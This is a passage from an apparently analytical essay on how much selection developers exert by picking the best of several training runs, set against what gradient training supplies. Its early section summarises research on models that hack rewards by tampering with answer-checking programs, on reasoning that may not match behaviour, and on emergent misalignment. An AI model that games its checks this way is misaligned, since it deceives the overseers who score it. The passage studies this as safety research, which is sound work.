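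As in the BERT experiments, training runs of much larger models can be nearly identical in one trait and still differ in another. A developer who wanted a model that reasons in Greek could not have selected for that trait among these three networks, but she would have gained a lot by avoiding the one that failed at logic.

### Safety-relevant behaviour

Evidence on traits that matter for safety is newer and comes from fewer runs. One such trait is whether a model acts on the reasoning it writes out, which matters to people who monitor the reasoning to predict what the model will do. In one experiment, *Why2Speak* (2026) used reinforcement learning with two rewards, one for accuracy and one for faithful reasoning, with three seeds for each, and measured how strongly the model's behaviour depended on its reasoning. The three runs rewarded for accuracy scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the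 three rewarded for faithfulness scored +0.063, +0.080 and +0.110.

Each run's effect was statistically significant against its own controls, so the difference between a positive and a negative score is probably real. Depending on the seed, a developer who rewarded only accuracy could have got a model as faithful as any in the experiment or one with a negative score. The runs that rewarded faithfulness had a higher average score and a narrower range, but three runs are too few to show that the reward reliably reduces variation.

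*Reward hacking* is another such trait. A model hacks its reward when it gets a high score through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, for example by tampering with the program that checks its answers. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied when this begins by training models with 0.6 and 4 billion weights on programming problems with deliberate loopholes, and recording the first training step at which at least half of a model's attempts were hacks.

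This step varied considerably between runs of the same recipe. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight recipes ten times, then repeatedly split the ten runs into two groups of five. The two groups' median onsets differed by 23.5% on average. If onset times roughly follow a bell curve, the standard deviation of single runs is about 40% of the typical onset. A simulator they had fitted to other, smaller runs predicted the median with an average error of 11.3%, which was better than five real runs did.

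A developer who stops every run at the same step may therefore find that some of her networks hack most of the time and others don't. If she selects the ones that don't, she may be selecting partly for networks that take longer to start hacking. A network that hasn't started may still do so if she continues training it with the same loopholes.

Changing the recipe can have an even larger effect. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to search for a better order of training problems, and training with the resulting recipe lasted 96.6% longer before hacking took over.

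The most direct evidence on misaligned behaviour comes from studies of *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow training on something bad, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned twelve openly available models on insecure code, with two seeds each. They rated how aligned each model's answers were on a ten-point scale and compared them with those of a copy fine-tuned on secure code. Two models became significantly misaligned with both seeds, and three with only one. Their table lists the other seven as unaffected, although their text gives the number as six.

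The three mixed cases are only weak evidence that the seed decided whether the model became misaligned. For Llama-3.1-70B, insecure code worsened the score with both seeds, by 0.99 points with one (not statistically significant) and by 2.06 points with the other (significant). With only two runs, it is hard to say how much of that gap is real. The same seed gave the larger effect in all five affected models. This would happen by chance one time in sixteen, so it could be a coincidence, but the order of the training examples with that seed could also have been particularly harmful.

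As with reward hacking, the seed may affect when misalignment begins. Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last saved version of each model that was not yet significantly misaligned. For Qwen3-235B, this came at step 24 of 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other. For DeepSeek-V3.1, it came at step 8 with both seeds. A developer who stopped both Qwen runs at step 20 would probably have had one acceptable network and one misaligned one.

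Other work suggests that chance in training has less influence than the data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on good and bad advice in several fields, with three seeds for each dataset. Only the bad advice produced misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for a network that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned, and found no strong example. This is evidence against such networks being common and easy to find. It doesn't rule them out, because the search covered one narrow task and changed the schedule, which is part of the recipe.

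### What is missing for the largest models

Much less is known about repeated pretraining of large models. According to Van der Wal and colleagues, Madaan and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B ten times with different seeds in 2024, but the intermediate versions are not public. That model has about a hundredth as many weights as DeepSeek-V3.1. Nobody seems to have published figures for repeated pretraining of models as large as the leading ones, presumably because of the cost. Studies of fine-tuning cover larger models, but Schreiber and Goldstein had only two runs for each model.

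The trends at smaller sizes don't clearly predict how much runs of larger models will differ. The programming models varied less at 32 billion weights than at 7 billion, but the mathematics models in *The Illusion of Diversity* varied about equally at both sizes. The only two failed runs in *PolyPythias* were at the largest size. D'Amour and colleagues found that a bigger image classifier trained on far more data still varied much more on altered photographs than on ordinary ones. These results don't justify assuming that scale removes underspecified traits, or that their spread in a small model carries over to a large one.

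### Which traits vary enough to select?

When training is stable, runs of the same recipe differ so little in ordinary accuracy that a developer gains almost nothing by picking the top scorer, even if her test appears to show a clear winner. The differences are real when some runs fail, as with BERT-Large or the Greek model, and a simple test is then enough to avoid the bad ones. Most of the benefit of choosing comes from rejecting failures, and it shrinks once the developer has fixed whatever made the recipe unstable.

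Underspecified traits offer much more to select from if some runs have the trait and others don't. In the older experiments, this was true of shortcuts in reading, reliance on stereotypes and accuracy on altered images. Ordinary accuracy predicts these traits poorly, so a developer has to test directly for the one she wants to select. How much she gains from a given amount of variation depends on how many runs she trains and how reliable her test is.

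Among safety-relevant traits, the onset of reward hacking has the best evidence of being selectable, because Deng and colleagues repeated each of their main recipes ten times. Faithful reasoning also looks selectable, but only a few runs support this. Emergent misalignment probably varies too little to select on in models that became misaligned with both seeds or with neither. The three models that became misaligned with only one seed are the most promising ones to check for variation, and more runs of them would show whether the seed caused the difference.

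## How much selection does picking the best of N runs exert?

Suppose one in a thousand runs of a training recipe produces a network with a certain trait, such as a habit of flattering its users. A developer trains ten networks and keeps one. The network she keeps can have the trait only if at least one of the ten does. Each run lacks the trait with probability 0.999, so all ten lack it with probability 0.999^10, or about 99%. The chance that she keeps a network with the trait is therefore at most 1%, however she chooses.

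In general, if a fraction *p* of runs has some property, the network she picks from *N* independent runs has it with probability at most

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* ≤ *Np*

The left side is the probability that at least one of the runs has the property. The right side adds up *N* chances of *p*, which overcounts the cases where several runs have it. The two are almost equal for a rare property, at 0.996% and 1% in the example, but *Np* is useless as a limit for a common one. If 30% of runs have a property, at least one of ten runs has it 97% of the time, while *Np* is 300%.

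The limit is the same whether the developer keeps the top scorer, follows her intuition, or uses some future method for reading a network's intentions from its weights. It also applies to traits that she never thought about and that happen to accompany a high score. She reaches the limit exactly when she always picks a network with the trait if any of the ten has it.

Halving the set of possible outcomes doubles the probability of each outcome that remains, so one bit of selection can also be counted as one doubling. Picking one run from *N* multiplies the probability of any property by at most *N*, or log2 *N* doublings, which is why the cap in the reply to the evolutionary argument is log2 *N* bits.

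The simpler limit, *Np*, holds even when the runs aren't independent. Ten fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network may share many of its faults, but the chance that at least one of them has a trait still can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. If the candidates come from different recipes, the limit is the sum of each recipe's chance of producing the trait. For example, if nine recipes each produce a model that flatters users one time in a thousand and a tenth does so one time in ten, the limit is 10.9%. Nearly all of that comes from the tenth recipe rather than from the developer's choice among the runs.

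A similar argument gives an upper limit on the expected damage. Suppose each network would do an amount of damage in use that is never negative. The chosen network can't do more damage than all *N* would do together, and the expected total for all *N* is *N* times the average. Choosing among ten runs therefore raises the expected damage at most tenfold, even if the developer's test favours the most harmful networks.

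*New paper* (2015), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a close parallel in the design of cautious AI systems. A *quantilizer* ranks the actions that a trusted source might recommend and picks at random from, say, the top 10%, rather than taking the action that looks best. Taylor, who developed the idea, proved that the expected cost of doing this is at most ten times that of relying on the trusted source. A comment in the forum discussion *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests that taking the best of *N* sampled actions is simpler and almost as good.

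### The average amount of selection

A typical choice exerts less selection than the cap. The best of ten runs is in the top tenth of what the recipe can produce only 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). The rest of the time, none of the ten runs is that good.

The usual measure of the average is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. Selection raises or lowers the developer's probability of ending up with each network by some factor, which we can count in doublings. The KL divergence is the average number of doublings, with each network weighted by its probability after selection.

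The calculation uses *u*, the share of the recipe's runs that a network outscores. A network that beats 90% of them has a *u* of 0.9. Without selection, all values of *u* from 0 to 1 are equally likely. If the developer keeps the best of *N* runs, a network at *u* becomes *N* × *u*^(*N*−1) times as likely, because any of the *N* runs could be that network and each of the other *N* − 1 has probability *u* of scoring lower.

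Picking the best of ten runs makes a network at the very top 10 times as likely as it would be with a single run, and one that beats 90% of runs 3.9 times as likely. A network that beats only half of runs becomes about 50 times less likely. One that beats 77% of runs is about as likely either way.

The average of log2 *u* over the chosen networks is −(1/*N*) × log2 *e*, where *e* is about 2.718. Averaging the doublings then gives

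KL divergence = log2 *N* − ((*N* − 1)/*N*) × log2 *e*

Since log2 *e* is about 1.44, the average is never more than 1.44 bits below the cap. For ten runs, the cap is 3.32 bits and the average is 1.30 bits lower, or 2.02 bits.

Published work on this formula concerns choosing among a language model's answers to one prompt, rather than among training runs. The model writes several answers, and a program keeps the one that scores highest. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that the formula, which several earlier papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound, and gave a simple example in which it is far too high. If a model can give only two answers, one good and one bad, with equal probability, then best-of-*N* selection can at most double the probability of the good one. The KL divergence therefore never exceeds one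 bit, while the formula's value keeps growing with *N*.

The same mathematics applies to training runs as well as text because it requires only *N* independent draws from a fixed distribution and a score that ranks them. Runs of one recipe with different seeds meet both conditions, although Beirami and colleagues don't extend the mathematics to training runs.

The formula suits training runs better than answers in one respect. Beirami and colleagues show that it is nearly exact when the same outcome is unlikely to occur twice. Two seeds will almost never produce identical weights, whereas a model may easily write the same short answer twice.

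*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the proof to infinite sets of outcomes and to scores that can tie, as when two networks do equally well on a test. The formula is exact if the score varies continuously and gives every outcome a different value. Otherwise it is an upper bound. This follows from the data processing inequality, by which blurring or merging outcomes can never make two distributions easier to tell apart.

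This matters to a developer who cares about one yes-or-no trait. If half of her runs have a fault and she can detect it perfectly, choosing from ten runs reduces her chance of ending up with a faulty network from 1 in 2 to 1 in 1,024. That is 0.99 bits of selection on the fault, rather than 2.02. Choosing further among the networks without the fault affects other traits.

Mroueh also gives bounds for the Rényi divergences, a family of measures that includes the KL divergence and can give more weight to the largest increases in probability. As that weight grows without limit, the bound rises to log *N*. The scale thus runs from the KL divergence, which reflects the average increase, to the cap, which limits the largest increase.

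### What more runs buy

The developer's performance gain depends on how widely her scores are spread. The table gives the expected gain for normally distributed scores (a bell curve). *Sampling with Costs* (2015) reports the value for ten candidates, and the other gains follow from the same calculation, the expected value of the largest of *N* random draws.

| Runs (*N*) | Cap (bits) | KL divergence (bits) | Expected gain in score (standard deviations) | Highest possible chance of a 1-in-1,000 trait |
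|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 2.02 | 1.54 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 6.64 | 5.22 | 2.51 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 8.52 | 3.24 | 63.2% |

Raising the cap by one bit requires doubling the number of runs. Going from 10 runs to 20 adds one bit to the cap and about 0.33 standard deviations to the expected best score. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 also adds one bit, but it takes a thousand more runs and raises the expected best score by only about 0.2 standard deviations. The gain from each extra run shrinks even faster than the gain from each doubling, falling from 0.56 standard deviations for the second run to about 0.05 for the eleventh.

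*Sampling with Costs* concludes that looking at another candidate is worthwhile only while the expected gain exceeds the cost of looking. Searching for very good candidates is therefore worthwhile only when each one costs very little.

The gain in score grows more slowly than the bits do. Mroueh proved that, for scores whose extremes are no more common than under a normal distribution, the gain is at most about 1.18 × √(KL divergence in bits) standard deviations. Four times as many bits therefore only doubles the limit. For 100 runs the limit is 2.69, slightly above the actual gain of 2.51. The same limit applies to any other method that shifts the outcomes by the same KL divergence.

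The gain from picking the best run depends on the shape of the distribution. If a recipe occasionally produced an extraordinarily good network, choosing among many runs could gain more than the table suggests. Unstable training usually produces the opposite shape, with most runs close together near the top and a few failures far below. The developer then gains less than the table suggests, because the best run is only slightly better than an ordinary successful one.

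### When the test is noisy

All the gains in the table are gains in *score*. Part of the winner's lead is usually luck with the questions, so its real advantage is smaller:

real gain = reliability × apparent gain

The equation follows from a standard result about normal distributions. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) applies this result to an employer who sees only noisy measurements of each applicant, such as interview scores. If half of the variance in the scores is noise, applicants who score 10 points above the mean are, on average, only 5 points better than the mean applicant. This is the breeder's equation, with the interview's reliability as the heritability.

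The small image classifiers in Jordan's experiment are an extreme case. Their scores had a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points and a reliability of about 1/20. A developer who trained 100 of them and kept the best should expect it to score 2.51 standard deviations, or about 0.38 points, above average. Only about 1/20 of that lead, or 0.02 points, would be a real advantage.

The true accuracy of these networks had a standard deviation of 0.033 points, so a real gain of 0.02 points is about 0.56 standard deviations. The table gives the same figure for two runs and a perfect test. Picking the best of a hundred runs with this test therefore selects for real accuracy about as strongly as picking the better of two with a perfect test. Picking one run from a hundred can exert up to 6.64 bits of selection, but nearly all of that selection acts on luck with the test questions.

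Training 1,000 classifiers instead of 100 would raise the real gain by less than a third. A test with ten times as many questions would raise the reliability to about one third and the real gain to about 0.05 points, with no extra training. *Sampling with Costs* makes the related point that more accurate measurements can make it worthwhile to look at more candidates.

Picking the best of ten runs exerts at most 3.32 bits of selection on either fine-tuned BERT model, but the real gain depends on the model. With BERT-Base, a developer should expect an apparent gain of about 1.2 points and a real gain of less than 0.1. With BERT-Large, the figures would be about 3.4 and 3.0 points if its scores were normally distributed. They probably aren't, because some of its runs fail badly, so the real gain is likely to be smaller.

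The correction assumes that the test's errors are random, in which case extra runs may be wasteful but do no harm on average. If the test consistently overrates a certain kind of candidate, picking the best of more candidates can make the real result worse. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows this for answers from language models.

### How many candidates developers compare

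*Tulu 3* (2024) contains the clearest documented case of choosing a seed. It describes how its developers turned pretrained Llama 3.1 models into assistants. They ran the first stage, fine-tuning on example conversations, with five seeds for the 8-billion-weight model and three for the 70-billion-weight model, and kept the best run of each size.

The smaller model's five runs had average test scores of 59.8, 59.8, 59.8, 59.9 and 60.1, so the winner was about 0.2 points above the mean. The larger model's three runs scored 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6, so the winner was about 1.1 points above the mean. Picking one of five runs exerts at most 2.3 bits of selection, and picking one of three exerts at most 1.6. The larger model still gained about five times as much from selection, because its runs differed more. How much of either gain was real depends on how reliable the tests are, which can't be determined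 from these scores.

One fine-tuning run took 192 chip-hours for the smaller model (32 graphics chips for 6 hours) and 3,200 for the larger one (64 chips for 50 hours). The larger model's two extra runs therefore used 6,400 chip-hours, not counting testing. The developers then continued training from the weights of the selected runs, so the chance features of those runs could pass into the finished assistants.

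They also tried averaging the weights of two runs, which is called a *model soup*. The best soup scored 60.2 at the smaller size and 72.5 at the larger, about the same as the best single runs, so they kept the single runs. If they had used a soup, the limit of *Np* would not have applied, because the average of two networks is a new network that may have traits neither original had.

In the final stage, reinforcement learning, they chose among versions of the network saved during a single run. They evaluated a version every 40 to 100 steps and kept the one that did best on their development tests. Each version was trained from the one before, so the versions are not independent, and ten of them usually vary less than ten separate runs.

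Choosing among seeds was a small part of the selection that went into *Tulu 3*. The paper lists fourteen of the data mixtures tried for a middle stage, which trained the models on preferences between answers. Their average scores ranged from 60.5 to 62.3. With one mixture and the larger model, changing only the step size moved the score from 71.1 to 74.4, a wider gap than the 2.6 points between the best and worst seeds in the first stage. Some of that gap may be luck if each score came from a single run. But the benefit of a better step size carries over to new runs, unlike that of a lucky seed.

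*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports larger numbers of candidates on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score. The study found that the site allowed some companies to test many models privately and publish only the score they preferred. It counted 27 private models from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. Meta's total was 43 when the study included a separate leaderboard for vision.

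| Choice | Candidates | Cap (bits) | What differed between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tulu 3*, 70 billion weights | 3 | 1.6 | Seed |
| *Tulu 3*, 8 billion weights | 5 | 2.3 | Seed |
| Google's private models | 10 | 3.3 | Not disclosed |
| Meta's private models, main leaderboard | 27 | 4.8 | Not disclosed |
| Meta's private models, including vision | 43 | 5.4 | Not disclosed |

The figures for Google and Meta are upper limits, calculated as if all the candidates competed for one place. Llama 4 was a family of models, so the number competing for each place was probably smaller. There is also no evidence that the candidates were runs of one recipe with different seeds. According to Singh and colleagues, developers commonly finish with several candidates that are good at different tasks because their settings or post-training differed. Choosing among those is mostly selection among recipes.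 It is unclear how much the choice affected the product, because Chatbot Arena did not ensure that the version on its leaderboard was the one the public could use.

To test how much luck could contribute to a score, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is a 95% margin, the standard deviation due to luck is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 22 points too high. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

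They also simulated the advantage of private testing. Their paper gives it as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. These figures are hard to reconcile, but the direction of the effect is clear. In another of their simulations, a company whose models were weaker on average overtook a stronger rival because it could pick its best from several while the rival submitted only one.

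Private testing also lets a company collect more of the visitors' questions, because its models answer more of them, and this benefit is separate from selection. With three variants instead of one, Singh and colleagues raised their share of the questions from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, increasing the proportion of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from none to 70% raised its win rate on a closely related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. A company that trains on such data is no longer using the site as a held-out test, and the limit of log2 *N* bits doesn't apply to what its models learn from the data.

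Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score and limit how many variants each company tests at once, for example to three. Choosing among three variants would exert at most 1.6 bits of selection, although a company could still submit one batch after another.

### Pretraining and cheaper candidates

Choosing among fully pretrained models is much more expensive. A developer who follows Pope's advice and spends her budget on one large run does not select among pretraining runs.

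Selection can cost less per bit when the developer chooses among fine-tuning runs instead of pretraining runs. If fine-tuning a model costs 1% as much as pretraining it, the developer could fine-tune 100 copies of one pretrained model for the price of pretraining a second. Choosing among those copies supplies up to 6.6 bits, compared with at most 1 bit for choosing between two pretrained models.

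Choosing among fine-tuned copies, though, acts on different variation than choosing among pretraining runs. The copies all start from the same pretrained weights, and D'Amour and colleagues' measurements of gender stereotypes show that chance differences from pretraining can survive fine-tuning. If the pretrained model has an unwanted trait that fine-tuning almost never removes, the probability *p* that a copy lacks the trait is close to zero, and 100 copies may not be enough to find one. A second pretraining run might lack the trait from the start.

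Gan and Isola (2026) describe a method that needs no training run for each candidate. It makes random changes to the weights of a pretrained model, tests the resulting versions and keeps the best. This works badly for small models, because random changes very rarely produce a version that is good at a given task. Gan and Isola report that such versions are common enough around the weights of a large model for random sampling to find them quickly.

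The limit of *Np* applies to each version that the method keeps, although these candidates are not runs in the sense used here. Small and large models differ in *p*. If one random change in a million helps with a task, a thousand candidates will include a helpful one at most 0.1% of the time, but if one in a hundred helps, they will almost certainly include several. Each candidate only has to be tested, so a developer can use a far larger *N*, but picking the best of even a million candidates supplies at most 20 bits.

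## How much does gradient training itself supply?

Suppose one in a million networks with random weights does some task as well as a trained network. Without training, a developer would have to test about a million random networks to expect to find one that good, and picking one network from a million supplies at most 20 bits of selection. Gradient descent raises the chance of getting such a network from one in a million to near certainty, which is about 20 doublings, so it is equivalent to about 20 bits of selection.

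If a randomly drawn network has probability *p* of doing as well as the trained one, training supplies −log2 *p* bits. This measure is the most directly comparable with the cap of log2 *N* bits for choosing the best of *N* runs, because it is the amount of selection among random networks that training replaces. Other measures count the information that a network's weights can hold, or the information in the data and rewards it learns from.

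### Drawing a language model at random

For any useful network, *p* is far too small for anyone to find the network by drawing weights at random. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates it for a language model with 31 million weights from the Pythia suite. The chance that random weights, set as they are at the start of training, would give a network that behaves like the trained one is about 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8), where the second number is a one followed by 360 million zeros. Each factor of ten is worth 3.32 bits, so the total is about 1.2 billion bits. A developer who trained one network for every atom in the observable universe, roughly 10^80 of them, and kept the best could apply only about 266 bits of selection.

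Scherlis and Belrose got this figure by measuring how far they could move the trained network's weights in a random direction before its predictions differed from the original's by a small fixed amount, a KL divergence of about 0.014 bits. They repeated this in 1,000 directions. They used the distances to calculate the size of the region where the network behaves almost as it did before, and from that the chance that random weights land there.

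Most random directions leave this region quickly, but a few stay inside it for a long way, so a simple estimate of its size is usually far too small. Scherlis and Belrose improved the estimate by favouring directions in which the network's behaviour changes little. They also show that such an estimate has at most a 1 in 10^*m* chance of being *m* orders of magnitude too large. The region is therefore almost certainly no smaller than they estimated, which makes their figure of 1.2 billion bits an upper limit on the number of bits.

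The figure doesn't depend much on how similar the predictions have to be. The estimated volume grew roughly as the threshold to the power *n*/2, where *n* is the number of weights. Raising the threshold a hundredfold therefore multiplies the volume by 10^*n*, which removes about 31 million of the 360 million zeros and still leaves over a billion bits.

A bigger problem is that a developer would accept any network that does as well as this one, including those she would have got from other seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues found that such networks answer many questions differently. If training could equally well have ended in any of 2^*M* such regions, it supplied only 1.2 billion minus *M* bits, and chance settled the other *M*. Some of the alternatives are trivial, such as the 1,000! versions of the same network made by reordering 1,000 interchangeable units in one layer, but those account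 for only about 8,500 bits. Nobody knows how many genuinely different networks would do as well.

### Guess and check

For very small tasks, researchers have generated random networks until one worked. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) calls this guess-and-check. Their slides describe networks with over 10,000 weights and training sets of 2 to 32 images from two categories. The researchers set every weight to a random value between −1 and 1 and kept a network if it classified all the training images correctly. On 10,000 test images, the networks they kept did about as well as networks trained by gradient descent.

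The networks in this experiment were large enough to fit the training images and still get all 10,000 test images wrong, yet random draws seldom produced anything like that. Chiang and colleagues argue that this is because good solutions take up more of the space of possible weights than bad ones. Many researchers had instead credited gradient descent with steering networks towards solutions that work on new data.

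If a random network's answers were coin flips, about 1 in 4.3 billion networks would get 32 images right, which is 32 bits of selection. A computer can draw that many small networks, but each additional image can add as much as one more bit, so the method soon needs too many draws to be feasible. Matching an ordinary trained network would also take more draws, because most of the random networks that got every image right had a higher training error than gradient descent reaches. The two methods performed alike only when Chiang and colleagues compared networks with similar errors.

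The conference slides, *Loss Landscapes are all you need* (2023), acknowledge that the experiments showed no direct link between gradient descent and volume. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues had looked for such a link in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks on the same small task, such as sorting images into two categories, and counted how often each pattern of answers on a test set appeared. They then estimated how often a random network that fits the training data would give the same pattern. The two frequencies agreed well, even though the estimates varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude across patterns.

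To a first approximation, gradient descent on these tasks finds what a developer would find by drawing networks at random until one fitted, but much faster. This is good evidence for using −log2 *p* to measure what training supplies. However, it comes only from small tasks, and Mingard and colleagues estimated the random frequencies with an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

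The network's architecture contributes to the result in both methods. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reproduced the guess-and-check result with a different measure of error, but did not reproduce it with an architecture that has no built-in preference for simple functions. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a related result about random networks that fit their training data. If a small network can explain the data, so many large networks behave the same way that a random draw is likely to pick one of them.

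In their result, the number of examples a random draw needs grows with the product of both networks' widths and depths. For a small network 10 units wide and 3 layers deep, and a large one 1,000 wide and 10 deep, that product is 300,000. The large network has about 9 million weights. The formula also has constants and logarithmic factors, so 300,000 is not a usable count of examples, but it shows that a simple task can require far fewer bits than the size of the network suggests. The 1.2 billion bits for Pythia come from a much harder task.

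### What the weights can hold

Another way to measure training is by how much information about the data ends up in the weights. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used data compression to measure this. If a model gives a token (a word or piece of a word) probability *q*, a program can encode that token in about −log2 *q* bits, so a text has a shorter code when the model predicts it better.

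Morris and colleagues trained language models on random sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possible tokens. Without a model, each token takes 11 bits to encode, so a sequence takes 704 bits. If a trained model gives every token in a sequence a probability of one half, the sequence takes only 64 bits. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so the model must have memorised the other 640 bits.

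As the training sets grew, the information each model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Using 32-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights can store about 29 billion bits. To match that by selection, a developer would need 2^(29 billion) runs, a number with about 8.7 billion digits.

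Other estimates of capacity are lower. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method and found about 0.78 bits per weight. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studied LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on, called an adapter, and leaving the pretrained weights unchanged. On one model the adapter stored 2.00 bits per weight, which may be below its capacity. Even at 0.78 bits per weight, the model with 8 billion weights could store over 6 billion bits, and the number of runs needed to match that by selection would have about 1.9 billion digits.

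All these figures are capacities, and a network trained on real text may hold less. Morris and colleagues measured capacity on models with at most 20 million weights, so applying their result to a model with 8 billion weights means extrapolating 400-fold.

When a developer selects among *N* files, her test only decides which one she keeps, so it can leave at most log2 *N* bits of information about the test in her network. Like the 29 billion bits, this is a limit on how much a network can absorb from outside.

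On random data, capacity also gives a lower limit for the like-for-like measure. The chance of guessing 1,000 unseen coin flips correctly is 1 in 2^1,000. Similarly, if training stores *B* bits about random data, a randomly drawn network has, on average, at most a 1 in 2^*B* chance of doing as well. The lower limit is not guaranteed for real text, because a random network may happen to share some of the text's patterns.

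### What a network learns from real text

Compression can also measure how much a network learned from real text, but not every bit it saves counts as learning. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, fine-tuning a model on random sequences shortened the code for new random sequences from 1,068 bits to about 840 bits each, saving almost 1.5 million bits over 6,400 new sequences. The model had memorised none of these sequences. It had only learned what such sequences generally look like, and the total saving grew in proportion to the number of sequences encoded.

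A better method is to encode each token just before the network trains on it, add up the bits, and subtract the number needed to encode the same text at the network's final error, or *loss*. Suppose a network trains once on a billion tokens, and its loss averages 4 bits per token over training and ends at 3. Encoding the text as the network trains takes 4 billion bits, and encoding it at the final loss takes 3 billion. The network's learning accounts for the difference of 1 billion bits.

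Only the code length above the final loss counts as learning, because the remaining 3 bits per token are what the finished network still can't predict. They may include a stranger's surname, or the writer's choice between "big" and "large". Details like these appear on every page, so counting them would make the network seem to learn more from a longer text even if it had learned nothing more. Scherlis and Belrose similarly divide the description length of a dataset into the bits that specify the network, which are what training put into the weights, and the bits needed to describe the data given the network.

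The measure can still overstate what a network has learned. If a network needs a thousand examples to learn one simple rule, each example adds extra bits to the total. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. If its average loss exceeded its final loss by just 0.002 bits per token, the total would be 30 billion bits, about the most its weights could hold. A difference of 0.1 bits per token would give 1.5 trillion bits, about fifty times that capacity.

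The philosopher Toby Ord compares the two quantities for GPT-4 in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He assumes a trillion weights and 10 trillion training tokens, which gives about 3 bits of capacity per token. He thinks a perfect learner would need about that much. The model with 8 billion weights has only one bit of capacity for about every 500 training tokens. Pretraining supplies at least billions of bits in both cases, but multiplying the number of tokens by a few bits each can overstate the total a thousandfold.

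### One bit per episode

Reinforcement learning supplies much less information than ordinary training on text, which gives the network the correct answer for every token. In reinforcement learning, the network may write thousands of tokens and then receive a single score for the whole attempt, or *episode*. In *LoRA Without Regret*, John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines argue that each episode therefore supplies only about one bit.

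In one experiment, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, which supplied about 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each question, which supplied about 5.3 million bits at the same rate. These figures are upper limits for right-or-wrong marks, because a mark carries a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. It carries 0.47 bits at a 10% success rate and none if the model always fails.

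To match 320,000 bits by selection, a developer would need to choose among so many runs that their number would be about 96,000 digits long. Selection also makes poor use of test results. If she tests ten networks on 10,000 questions each, she gets 100,000 right-or-wrong marks but uses them only to choose one network, which supplies at most 3.3 bits.

The experiments in *LoRA Without Regret* fit the estimate of 320,000 bits. An adapter with 3 million weights learned the mathematics problems as well as a model in which all 8 billion weights could change. This doesn't confirm the estimate, since 3 million weights can hold far more bits than that. The true amount may also be much smaller. Gan and Isola cite an experiment in which a model learned mathematical reasoning tasks through changes to only 13 numbers. At 32 bits each, training can't have put more than 416 bits into them.

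### Guessing after pretraining

Gan and Isola's tests of random changes to a pretrained model's weights suggest that selection can sometimes replace this stage of training. Their *solution density* is the probability that a random change improves the model's score by at least a given margin. This is the *p* of the like-for-like measure, with the pretrained model as the starting point. On some tasks most random changes improved accuracy, so getting some improvement took less than one bit.

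They then tried 5,000 random changes, kept the best 50 and let those 50 networks vote on each answer. This mostly matched or beat two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, with the same amount of training computation. There are about 2^400 ways to pick 50 networks from 5,000, so the choice supplied at most about 400 bits. Keeping only one network would have supplied at most log2 5,000, or 12.3 bits.

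Several details make the result less striking. The single best network did much worse than the 50 together. The models trained by reinforcement learning usually answered only once. With a vote over 50 answers, their accuracy on a number puzzle called Countdown rose to about 79%, compared with 70% for a smaller run of the guessing method that tried 2,000 changes to the same model. Part of the guessing method's gain came from formatting. On a test of school mathematics, putting correct answers into the required format contributed 19.0 percentage points and correcting wrong answers 12.3, though GRPO also owed much of its gain to formatting.

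The method achieved almost nothing with networks that had no pretraining. Random changes are useful only after gradient descent has supplied billions of bits. The results therefore show that the last stage of training can require few bits, but not that selection could replace gradient descent from the start.

Theory also doesn't show that training or choosing is better in general. *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* (Somerstep, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning with best-of-*N* selection for generating strings of zeros and ones. Here best-of-*N* again means choosing among an unchanged model's answers, not among training runs.

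Fine-tuning did better than best-of-*N* when the learner could represent the right solution, because it handled long answers better. For example, if only one string of 20 binary digits is correct, an unchanged model guessing at random needs about a million tries, whereas a trained model can learn the digits one by one. When the learner could not represent the right solution, best-of-*N* could do better, depending on the type of failure. A method that supplies more bits can therefore still do worse if the learner can't represent the solution.

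### Weights, behaviour and knowledge

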